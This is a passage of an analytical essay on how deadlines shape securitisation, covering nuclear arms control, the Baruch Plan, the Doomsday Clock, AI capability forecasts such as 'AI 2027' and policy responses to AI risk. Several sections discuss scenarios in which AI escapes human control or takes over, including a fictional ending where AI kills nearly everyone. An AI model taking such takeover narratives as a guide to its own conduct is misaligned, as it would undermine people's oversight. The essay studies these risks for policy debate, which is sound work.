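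Sears's theory fits this case well, because no country's military strength depended on refrigerants and spray cans and so nobody feared falling behind a rival. But an explanation based on time fits too. Manufacturers could develop substitutes within a few years, so the remedy was quick as well as fairly cheap. Governments also relied on an ordinary treaty and trade restrictions, which few people would call exceptional by Floyd's standard, so the ozone treaty is a better example of political urgency than of securitisation.

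The ban on biological weapons is more informative, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to it while they were rivals. President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought they had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons. This suggests that rivalry mainly blocks agreement on weapons the rivals consider useful. Sears could reply that the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in nuclear weapons by then, so the distribution of power was more stable than in 1946.

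### How a short deadline can favour the nation

Time could still matter within Sears's theory by influencing whether humanity or the nation becomes the referent object. Suppose a government believes that an arms race will lead to a catastrophic war in 20 years, and that its rival will have a decisive weapon in 4. A treaty would take 6 years to negotiate and put into effect, while a larger arsenal would take 2 years to build. Subtracting the time each remedy needs gives

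*deadline to start the treaty = 20 − 6 = 14 years from now*

*deadline to start the arsenal = 4 − 2 = 2 years from now*

The government may believe both warnings and consider the catastrophic war far worse, but still build up its arsenal first because that deadline comes sooner. Its rival then has a reason to build more weapons too, which makes the treaty harder to negotiate. The government can also expand its arsenal without its rival's consent. A short deadline therefore tends to favour measures a government can take alone, which are usually national ones.

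One of Sears's own conditions, the stability of the distribution of power, may also implicitly depend on expectations about time. A distribution is unstable when people expect it to change soon, as Americans had reason to do in 1945.

### How long would the American monopoly last?

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes two very different forecasts of how soon other countries could catch up with the United States on nuclear weapons. In September 1944, before anyone had built an atomic bomb, the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant advised the American secretary of war that it could happen within four years. Many scientists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb, agreed that the Soviet Union would need only a few years. From November 1945 onwards, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, usually said it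 would take twenty years.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, almost five years after Bush and Conant's memorandum and about sixteen years earlier than Groves had expected.

Groves was confident because the United States and its allies were trying to buy up the world's uranium, a reason he kept secret. In December 1945 he claimed that they controlled 97 per cent of its output. Secrecy rules kept Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard from disputing his forecast effectively, and Groves persuaded President Truman that the monopoly would last. The secret evidence misled the people who had it, whereas in the later dispute over the missile gap, the secret evidence was better than the public warnings.

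Many officials also thought the Soviet economy was too badly damaged to support an atomic programme. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a calculation by the researcher Carl Shulman that casts doubt on this. Soviet output in 1946 was roughly 14 times the entire cost of the Manhattan Project, which had been spread over several years.

Scientists mostly used the short forecast to argue for international control, while Groves used the long one to argue for an American arsenal. But people could accept either forecast and draw the opposite conclusion. In surveys from September 1945, about 90 per cent of Americans thought the country could not keep the secret of the bomb for long, and about 70 per cent did not want to share it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 60 per cent held both views. In early 1946, Truman expected a long monopoly but still let his officials prepare a plan for international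 control.

| | Reason for international control | Reason for a national arsenal |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb within about 4 years | Trade the monopoly for an agreement while it is still worth something | Stay ahead of the Soviet Union for as long as possible |
| No Soviet bomb for about 20 years | There is time to negotiate from a position of strength | There is no need to give up such a lasting advantage |

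Szilard used time pressure for both purposes. In 1939, fearing a German bomb, he lobbied the American government to start an atomic programme. By 1945, with Germany defeated, he was warning that the Soviet Union would soon catch up and that an arms race would follow. He had good reasons to change his mind, mainly that the enemy he had feared was gone. Sears's theory emphasises this kind of change.

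The long forecast supported an American arsenal but gave little reason to build it quickly. In January 1946 military planners wanted 196 bombs, including a reserve, for an attack on 17 Soviet cities. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. Planners often did not know how many bombs existed, because the number was secret.

The build-up accelerated after the Soviet test of 1949, which led the United States to develop the hydrogen bomb, first tested in November 1952, and helped produce the rearmament plan in NSC-68. The Soviet test was only one cause, since American production had run into technical problems in the early years and the Korean War later loosened the budget. But once the scientists' forecast of a Soviet bomb had come true, it was most useful to people who wanted more weapons.

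### The Baruch Plan

The most detailed American proposal for international control came out in March 1946. Consultants wrote it for a committee led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a federal power agency. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did much of the drafting. The consultants thought that inspectors alone could not prevent cheating, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. It would spread these plants among several countries so that none would have a large lead if the system collapsed.

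Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". This was a securitising move on behalf of humanity, because he said survival was at stake and asked states to give up part of their sovereignty.

Baruch had also made the proposal much less attractive to Moscow. No country could veto the punishment of violators, which might include an atomic attack. The Soviet Union would have to permit a survey of its resources at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end and could abandon the process before then with little loss.

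Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse. States would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect. The veto would remain, and each country would punish violations under its own laws.

Each plan required the other side to take the dangerous step first, and neither side trusted the other to continue afterwards. This is the commitment problem that Fearon describes. Expectations about time probably made the problem worse. Baruch and his associates thought that the United States would stay ahead for decades without an agreement. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb and would have had to stop under an agreement. Each government could therefore think that it would do better by waiting. The evidence for this is stronger on the American side, because historians know less about Soviet decisions.

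In December 1946 the commission voted ten to none for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. By then neither side was negotiating seriously. Some American officials had supported international control mainly because it was popular, and expected to blame the Soviet Union when the talks failed. So international control had become official policy without much genuine acceptance.

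Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks had more than enough reasons to fail, and a more accurate forecast would probably not have prevented the failure. American support fell in 1946 as the Soviet Union became more assertive towards Turkey and newspapers reported on Soviet atomic spies. By the middle of 1947 even Oppenheimer wanted the United States to withdraw from the talks. If fear of an approaching Soviet bomb had been the main reason for supporting control, support should have grown as the bomb came nearer. Rivalry explains the outcome better, although the belief in a long monopoly helps explain why Baruch felt so little pressure to compromise.

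### Why the weapons stayed

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears's work but gives time a larger role. It begins with early disagreement about the bomb. Some scientists and politicians thought the bomb endangered all humanity and required extraordinary measures, even world government. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control.

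The doubters had reason for their view in 1946, when only about seven bombs existed and nobody could destroy civilisation. The claim that humanity was in danger was a forecast about arsenals that did not yet exist. By the time it was obviously true, armed forces, alliances and whole industries had grown up around nuclear weapons, which made them expensive and difficult to remove. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change when it is new, but people cannot yet agree on how much harm it will do. The deadline for preventing the arsenals may have passed before enough people believed in the danger.

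The second part of the argument concerns why nuclear weapons remain acceptable. Many people believe that they make major wars rarer, at the price of far greater destruction if one does occur. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, independently of other years. The chance during a president's four-year term is

*1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 4 per cent*

while over a century it is

*1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent*

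Each government gets the benefits of deterrence while in office and leaves most of the risk to later ones, so every generation can accept the same gamble for the same reason. Rendall (2022) warns in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* that this kind of pattern could continue until a nuclear war breaks out.

The article also cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought there was a sizeable chance that nuclear war would kill them. But most did not list nuclear war among their country's biggest problems, apparently because it seemed far off and beyond their control. This resembles McGillen's finding about messages that frighten people without offering a convincing remedy.

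After 2001, officials treated the unknown date of the next terrorist attack as a reason to act at once, but not knowing when a nuclear war might happen makes it easier to wait. A likely reason is that counter-terrorism mostly burdened suspects and travellers, whereas a government that disarms gives up weapons it relies on itself.

"Lock-in" may be too strong a word. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, and South Africa dismantled its small arsenal. But no great power has given up its weapons, and the remaining 12,000 warheads are more than enough for a catastrophe. Most of the reductions came as the Cold War ended, when Sears's theory would predict them.

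### The Doomsday Clock

Scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 to warn people about the bomb. In June 1947 the magazine put a clock on its cover, with midnight standing for catastrophe. The artist Martyl Langsdorf set it at seven minutes to midnight, mainly because that looked good.

Until his death in 1973, the magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided when to move the hands. Since then, a board of scientists and policy experts has reviewed the evidence and consulted a group of sponsors that includes Nobel laureates. The board uses no formula, and since 2007 it has considered climate change as well as nuclear weapons.

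| Year | Setting | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | First appearance |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | Hydrogen bombs |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War and a new arms treaty |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear tensions and slow action on climate change |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Decline of arms control and continued inaction on climate change |
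| 2026 | 85 seconds | Great-power rivalry and weakening cooperation |

Vuori (2010), in *A Timely Prophet?*, treats resets of the Doomsday Clock as securitising and desecuritising moves with a global referent object. Desecuritising an issue means returning it to ordinary politics. When the *Bulletin* moves the hands towards midnight, it claims that humanity needs protection, and when it moves them back, it says that the danger has eased. According to Vuori, the scientists' written arguments appeal to reason, while the image appeals to emotion. He thinks images can help or hinder a securitising move, but doubts that an image could securitise a new issue without words to fix its meaning.

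Another weakness of moves towards midnight is that no audience can grant the *Bulletin* what it asks for on humanity's behalf. Moves away from midnight have mostly followed events. In 1991, the superpowers had already agreed to cut their arsenals before the *Bulletin* moved the hands back to 17 minutes to midnight.

The Doomsday Clock looks like a countdown, but it gives no date and its hands can move backwards. A setting of 85 seconds to midnight therefore cannot expire as "12 years to limit climate change catastrophe" can, and no event short of catastrophe could show that the setting was wrong.

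Critics complain that the Doomsday Clock stops being informative if it is always close to midnight. Before 2020 its settings ranged from 2 to 17 minutes, but since then they have all been between 100 and 85 seconds. Nobody can say how much extra danger the latest move, from 89 to 85 seconds, represents. The Clock also has little room left to signal a sudden crisis. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that it does not track objective indicators of nuclear security, and called it a stunt.

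The *Bulletin* replies that the Clock was never meant to predict anything. It compares the board's work to a doctor's diagnosis, which combines many symptoms and test results in a single judgement. The board also explains the setting in a statement that recommends remedies. In January 2026 it gave an explanation close to Sears's, saying that Russia, China and the United States had become more aggressive and nationalistic and that their competition was undermining cooperation. Nine days later the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired.

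The reply works for the statement, which people can check and argue with, but less well for the number, which can't be checked later the way a doctor's diagnosis can. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 the Clock stood at seven minutes, so a reader who compares settings would conclude that 2026 is much more dangerous than the crisis was. The *Bulletin* explains that the crisis ended before it could react and that the Clock reflects longer trends. That is reasonable, but it makes the Clock least useful during acute crises, when the danger is greatest.

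The direction of a move still gives readers some idea of what the board thinks has changed, and the yearly announcement gets news coverage around the world. The board could make the announcement more informative by publishing each member's estimate of the chance that someone will use a nuclear weapon in the coming year. Readers could then compare the estimates over time and eventually see whose were reliable.

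### Existential security and its critics

Sears proposed a new framework for security policy called "existential security", in which governments would take humanity as the referent object and protect it through mutual restraint and greater resilience. He thought policies based on national security could make threats to humanity worse.

Hobson and Corry agree that Sears raised an important question, but worry that existential security could spread the habits of national security across the planet. A small elite from the most powerful countries might end up deciding what humanity's interest is and which measures protect it. They also object to blurring Corry's distinction between risks and threats. If distant risks justify emergency measures, governments could claim emergency powers over almost any activity that might one day be dangerous. Hobson and Corry's most extreme example is a proposal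 by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which they think leads to worldwide surveillance and pre-emptive policing.

This objection is stronger when the timeframe spans generations, because an emergency meant to protect people not yet born has no obvious end, and those people cannot vote to stop it.

The events of 1946 give the worry some support. Baruch spoke for humanity, but his plan would have preserved the American advantage until the last stage. *Splitting the Atom and Uniting the World* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis, describes how some Manhattan Project scientists campaigned after the war for a world government led by scientific expertise. A Soviet official or an American voter could reasonably have asked who would hold those experts to account. But the present system also concentrates power, since a few leaders can start a war that would kill people in every country, and those people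 would have no say in the decision.

Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, defends the framework and asks why states keep relying on deterrence when its failure could destroy them. He argues that nuclear weapons and familiar enemies give a state ontological security, a stable sense of who it is, and that leaders hold on to them even when this endangers its physical safety.

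That may be part of the explanation, but Lewis-Jones is too quick to conclude that states which practise deterrence cannot be seeking survival. A government may accept a small yearly chance of nuclear war because it fears a larger chance of invasion without nuclear weapons. Its estimates may be wrong, but it can make that choice without being attached to its identity. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia later invaded it. Other governments have noticed this, although Ukraine probably could not have used those warheads.

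Lewis-Jones recommends "common security", an idea associated with a 1982 commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme. Under it, states would seek security with their adversaries instead of against them, recognise one another's equal right to survive, and eventually disarm. He concedes that this will happen only if governments come to see humanity's survival as part of their national interest. In effect, he accepts much of Sears's diagnosis and tries to make the two referent objects, humanity and the nation, coincide.

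Common security does not have to create the global authority that Hobson and Corry fear, because states would remain in charge. Its weakness is that somebody still has to take the first irreversible step, a problem that helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

Lewis-Jones considers nuclear risk urgent because a war between great powers could escalate quickly. He cites 15 war games about a conflict over Taiwan, 3 of which ended in a large nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. The games show that escalation is plausible, but not how likely a war is or when one might start.

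Supporters of a more radical solution disagree about what could be ready in time. As Lewis-Jones recounts, Campbell Craig argues that only a world state with a monopoly on major weapons can remove the danger, and that governments must create it before a nuclear war because they could not afterwards. Daniel Deudney thinks states are far more likely to accept verified cuts in their arsenals than to hand decisive military power to a central body. If the danger is as near as Lewis-Jones fears, Deudney's proposal is the better one to start with, because governments could begin the cuts within a few years. But the rivalry between states would remain, and governments could later rebuild their arsenals.

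## Dates for advanced AI and the dispute over which harms come first

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, and the date depends heavily on the level chosen. No single event will show that AI has become as capable as people. By contrast, Groves and the scientists who argued about when the Soviet Union would have a bomb were predicting an event that everyone would recognise, because a nuclear test leaves radioactive dust that other countries can detect.

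The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, distinguishes several levels of AI capability. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is what the group means by AGI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental work.

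A company could reach both levels without harming anyone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists other things a date might refer to, including the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover by AI, and everyone's death. To get from a capability to a catastrophe, a forecaster has to add further claims, roughly

*chance of catastrophe = chance of the capability × chance that people then lose control of it × chance that they cannot regain control*

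Suppose that advanced AI has a 60 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2028, that people would then have a 20 per cent chance of losing control of it, and that half of such losses would be permanent. The chance of catastrophe is then 6 per cent. Raising the first figure to 90 per cent gives 9 per cent, while raising the second to 80 per cent instead gives 24 per cent. People who agree on the timeline can therefore disagree widely about the danger. The date of any catastrophe also depends on how long each step takes, which may be weeks or decades.

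### "AI 2027" and its revisions

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a story in which an American company automates its programming, then its research, and has superintelligent AI by the end of 2027 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Late that year, a small committee has to decide whether to slow down after signs emerge that the AI cannot be trusted. In one ending the company races on, and the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other the company slows down and people keep control. The story therefore places both the capability and the last chance to act in 2027, about three years before the catastrophe.

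The authors thought AGI was more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, but they did not think it would probably arrive by the end of that year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving before 2027, 18 per cent in 2027, 14 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029 and 8 per cent in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but there is a 77 per cent chance that AGI arrives later, and the median (the date by which it is as likely as not to have arrived) falls in 2030.

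The table gives median forecasts from two of the authors, mostly taken from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group reported in April 2026.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Eli Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
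| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Newspapers reported the later dates as a postponement of the end of humanity. The Daily Mirror promised to reveal exactly how long people had left, but the updated forecast did not predict when AI might destroy humanity, as eWeek noted in *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*. The AI Futures Project complained that several articles had compared the year it had previously considered most likely with newer median estimates, which exaggerated the change.

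Critics used the change to support their case. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had called the AI 2027 scenario fiction from the start. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that AGI was not coming during Donald Trump's second term and that national policy rested on a fantasy. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been misled.

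Within months the dates moved earlier, first because AI agents had become much better at programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*. Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the AI company Anthropic using inside information. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent.

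Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. A company with such an AI would rather have automated researchers alone than a team of the best human researchers without AI. They put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

Lifland's median forecast for the automated researcher moved by about three years in under three months, largely because of one report. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted that report's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat below half. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI completes much shorter tasks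 in real work than *AI 2027* projected, and that the gap is widening. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so some of the disagreement may come from looking at different companies.

The same group's *AI 2040* uses the year in its title as a goal. It proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). When Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduced an interview with Kokotajlo, they had to point out that the plan is not a prediction.

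Marcus's more serious charge than inaccuracy, made in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, is that people who wanted to slow AI down have sped it up, because their claims that AGI was near gave the companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that AI was critical to the nation's survival. The effect he describes resembles the nuclear case, where a short deadline favoured measures that a country could take alone. But before *AI 2027* came out, company leaders were already promising AGI within five years, and they had far more money and access, so it is hard to say how much the warnings added.

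### The record so far

A single story is a poor test of AI forecasting in general. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events. The public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though slightly. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

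| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
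| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd had already argued for short timelines and chose what to score, which is a reason for some caution, but he was more bullish than most and his own forecasts are among the worst misses. An older forecast erred in the same direction. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra compared the computing power available to AI with estimates of what human-level intelligence would need, and arrived at a date in the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that date was about twenty years too late.

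People who run AI companies have recently given much earlier dates. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In November his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI", a lower standard, before 2028, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. If Hassabis is as over-optimistic as Todd found company leaders to be, AGI could take up to nine years, arriving in about 2035. But Todd's correction is based on much shorter forecasts and may not apply to this one.

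### Has anyone cried wolf?

People who raise the cry-wolf objection assume that the dates given in warnings are too early. Recent forecasts of AI capability have instead been too late, with advances arriving sooner than predicted. Anyone who dismisses a near date because AI always takes longer than people say is therefore relying on a pattern that has not held for at least 18 months.

The audience may still remember the failed predictions better. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists at reading scans within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) cites this failure as a reason not to legislate on AI. Hinton now says that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on one former student who read scans all day and never talked to patients.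 American regulators have since approved many AI systems for interpreting scans, so his mistake was mainly in predicting how hospitals would use computers, not what computers could do. This is a good reason to distrust dates for job losses, but we can't infer much from it about dates for capabilities.

Other forecasts show the same split. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, and there have been none. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but asks where the predicted transformation is. Even *AI 2027* was more accurate about technology than about politics. Lifland and colleagues count their forecast of rising public attention to AI as their biggest error, because the survey they used showed no increase. They had also predicted that the Chinese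 government would pool the country's AI projects, which had not happened.

None of this tests the claim that very capable AI would escape human control, or that nobody could then regain it. A forecaster can be right about every benchmark and still be wrong about loss of control. A correct forecast of the capability date may even lead to another apparent false alarm. If an automated researcher arrives in 2027 and 2028 passes quietly, many people will conclude that the danger was imaginary, even though 2028 is also quiet in the story and the deaths come in 2030.

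Forecasters can reduce the confusion by saying in advance what would prove them wrong. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecast that events would clearly falsify this by the middle of that year. It also noted that only some of the company's statements seemed to imply a probability above 50 per cent. A missed date is much weaker evidence against a forecaster who gave it a one-in-four chance.

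### If catastrophe is sudden and near

Some researchers now think the point of no return could be months away. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants development paused until security and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) are much better.

The deadline for acting depends on how long the remedy takes. Suppose AI companies could halt training within two months of deciding to, a national law would take 18 months to pass and enforce, and an international agreement with inspections would take five years. These durations are illustrative, but the differences between them are probably realistic.

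| Point of no return | Latest start for a company pause | Latest start for a national law | Latest start for an international agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | End of October 2027 | Mid-2026 | End of 2022 |
| End of 2031 | End of October 2031 | Mid-2030 | End of 2026 |
| End of 2040 | End of October 2040 | Mid-2039 | End of 2035 |

In the first row, only the pause is still possible in December 2026. Each year of a pause delays the point of no return, and therefore the other deadlines, by about a year, though a pause does not by itself make AI safe. A four-year pause would move the deadline for the agreement from the end of 2022 to the end of 2026. Lifland and colleagues recommend roughly this order, with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

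The argument for exceptional measures is most persuasive here, because ordinary legislation would come too late. But it depends on the first column being right. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper, argues that drastic measures aimed at superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble electricity or the internet. Mowshowitz himself advises rejecting both plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that have no fallback if the crucial events come later.

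### If institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society, but expect the transformation to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast capabilities improve. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish new methods, the products built on them and the adoption of those products, and expect large effects to take decades.

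In the deadline formula, institutional delay moves the date of harm further away, which leaves more time for ordinary law. But slow institutions also take longer to produce remedies. If the delay adds ten years to the date of harm and five to the remedy, the deadline comes only five years later. Some harms may also not need society's cooperation. An AI company can let its systems take over research without waiting for hospitals, courts or banks to change. If a catastrophe began inside such a company, slow institutions would delay the remedy by five years without delaying the harm, so the deadline would come five years sooner.

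Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI could improve itself, and they want more evidence about it. They also want institutional reform and a society better able to absorb damage. These aims are sensible for almost any date at which advanced AI might arrive, but they take a long time to achieve, so Kapoor and colleagues' own view of institutions is a reason to start early.

### If the harm is already here

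Other critics think arguing about future dates is part of the problem. In a 2023 *Noema* article, the AI researcher Blake Richards and his co-authors warned that a focus on extinction in the distant future may keep people from dealing with what AI is doing to society now. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decision-making, also objects that talk of distant doom draws attention away from present harms. Timnit Gebru and three colleagues had made a similar argument in March 2023, two days after an open letter called for a six-month pause. Their reply, as described in *Future Shock*, listed the exploitation of workers, large-scale data theft, floods of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

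When a harm has already begun, the last date for starting a remedy in time to prevent it has passed, and the harm grows every month until somebody acts. That is a strong reason for political urgency but a weak one for emergency powers, which these critics mostly do not ask for. Gebru and her colleagues wanted rules on transparency and documentation, which a legislature can pass in the normal way. They also agreed with some of the open letter's recommendations, so the two sides compete for attention more than they disagree about remedies.

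In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, warnings of extinction did not consistently make the public care less about present harms. But legislators have limited time, so the date matters more to them than these critics tend to allow. If the danger is thirty years off, they can deal with today's harms first at little risk, but if Christiano is right, doing so could leave too little time to prevent a catastrophe.

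*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) tried to use evidence to settle which harms come first. It classed job losses, bias and concentrated power as already observable, and put misaligned superintelligence at least five to ten years away, partly because no system had shown sustained self-improvement and human researchers had made every major advance. Its evidence ended in November 2025. METR's findings a year later suggest that AI now causes most of the acceleration in AI development at one leading company, though they do not show an AI improving itself without human help. Ranking harms by visibility is also a weak method because a danger with a point of no return may become observable only after the deadline for preventing it has passed.

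### If harm accumulates

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) questions the assumption that present harms and existential catastrophe are separate subjects. On the usual view, which Kasirzadeh calls decisive, catastrophe comes as one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. On the accumulative view, many smaller harms (manipulated information, lost privacy, economic disruption, attacks on infrastructure) gradually weaken society until a shock causes irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares these harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually.

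Suppose an index of a society's ability to absorb shocks starts at 100 and falls by 4 points a year, because AI does damage faster than anyone repairs it. Below 40, any severe shock would cause collapse. The index reaches 40 after 15 years. If repairs take five years to work, they have to start by year 10, when the index is still at 60 and nothing has collapsed. The shock might come in year 16 or year 30, and people would then probably blame the shock for the collapse. If the index fell by 3 points a year instead of 4, the deadline for starting repairs would be year 15, but nobody can measure such an index to within a point, if at all.

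It is very hard to present this as an emergency. Each year of waiting loses 4 points out of 100, so a minister can always say, correctly for that year, that there is time for a consultation first. Privacy regulators, competition authorities and labour ministries are responsible for the remedies, and none of them needs special powers to begin. Emergency powers would also have to last as long as the erosion, which could be decades. A campaigner could invent a date for the threshold, but it would have even less basis than "12 years to limit climate change catastrophe". The process fits what Corry calls riskification, the long-term management of conditions that make harm possible, much better than securitisation.

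Societies adapt, as they did to earlier waves of fraud and propaganda, so the accumulative view holds only if the damage outpaces the repairs for many years. Kasirzadeh shows that this could happen but not that it is happening. Still, the work needed to prevent it overlaps with what critics of present harms already want, so little would be lost if the view were wrong.

### Policies that need no date

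The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that a small chance of vast harm deserves attention no matter when the harm might occur. A 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If those deaths lay thirty years away, a government that discounted them at 5 per cent a year would still count more than 18 million.

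This argument justifies research, monitoring and a place on the agenda. It does not show which danger to address first, since two dangers of equal size can have deadlines decades apart, and it gives no reason to bypass a parliament that still has time to act. It also needs some evidence for the 1 per cent figure, or anyone could demand the same attention for any imaginable disaster.

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, goes further and argues that strong policies do not depend on exact timelines. The table of deadlines supports this for some policies. Negotiations on an international agreement should already have started if the point of no return comes in 2031 or earlier, and if it comes in 2040, starting nine years too soon mainly wastes diplomats' time. A pause on development is harder to defend this way because the losses begin on the first day. A six-month pause taken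 ten years before the danger would probably achieve very little. A pause that lasts until developers can show that their systems are safe avoids that objection because its end depends on a condition rather than a date, but nobody can say in advance how long it would last or how large the losses would be.

Governments could also pass a law now that takes effect only when AI reaches a stated level, such as doubling the speed of AI research. The slow work of legislating would already be done, so if enforcement took three months, the government could wait until three months before the point of no return to invoke the law. Passing the law would take until mid-2028, which is too late if the point of no return comes at the end of 2027 but leaves plenty of time if it comes in 2031. Someone would have to measure inside the companies whether AI had reached the stated level, though, and Anthropic's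 redactions to METR's report suggest that outsiders may not see the measurements that matter most.

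## How warnings about AI became policy, 2023 to 2026

American officials described AI as a security matter years before they restricted any AI model. For *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined 25 American texts from government bodies, technical and scientific groups and the press. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. Following Corry, they treated named enemies and urgent calls to act as signs of threat language, and everyday dangers and ordinary regulation as signs of risk language.

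Warnings about AI as a threat to national security and as a threat to humanity were both common, and the choice between them depended largely on who was writing. In Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, "regulation" made up 20 per cent of the codes assigned to the text and "militarization" less than 2 per cent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, the figures were about 3 and 11 per cent, and the commission mentioned China 696 times. Most scientists and technical groups wrote about protecting humanity instead. In 2024, for example, an international group of researchers meeting in Beijing warned of existential risks to humanity "within our lifetimes".

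The counts partly reflect each body's mandate. A national security commission will write about rivals and armies however its members rank the dangers. The texts from Trump's first term contained more threat language than those from Biden's, but there were too few texts to separate the president's influence from the agency's. The method detects only attempts to securitise AI, so it cannot show whether any audience agreed.

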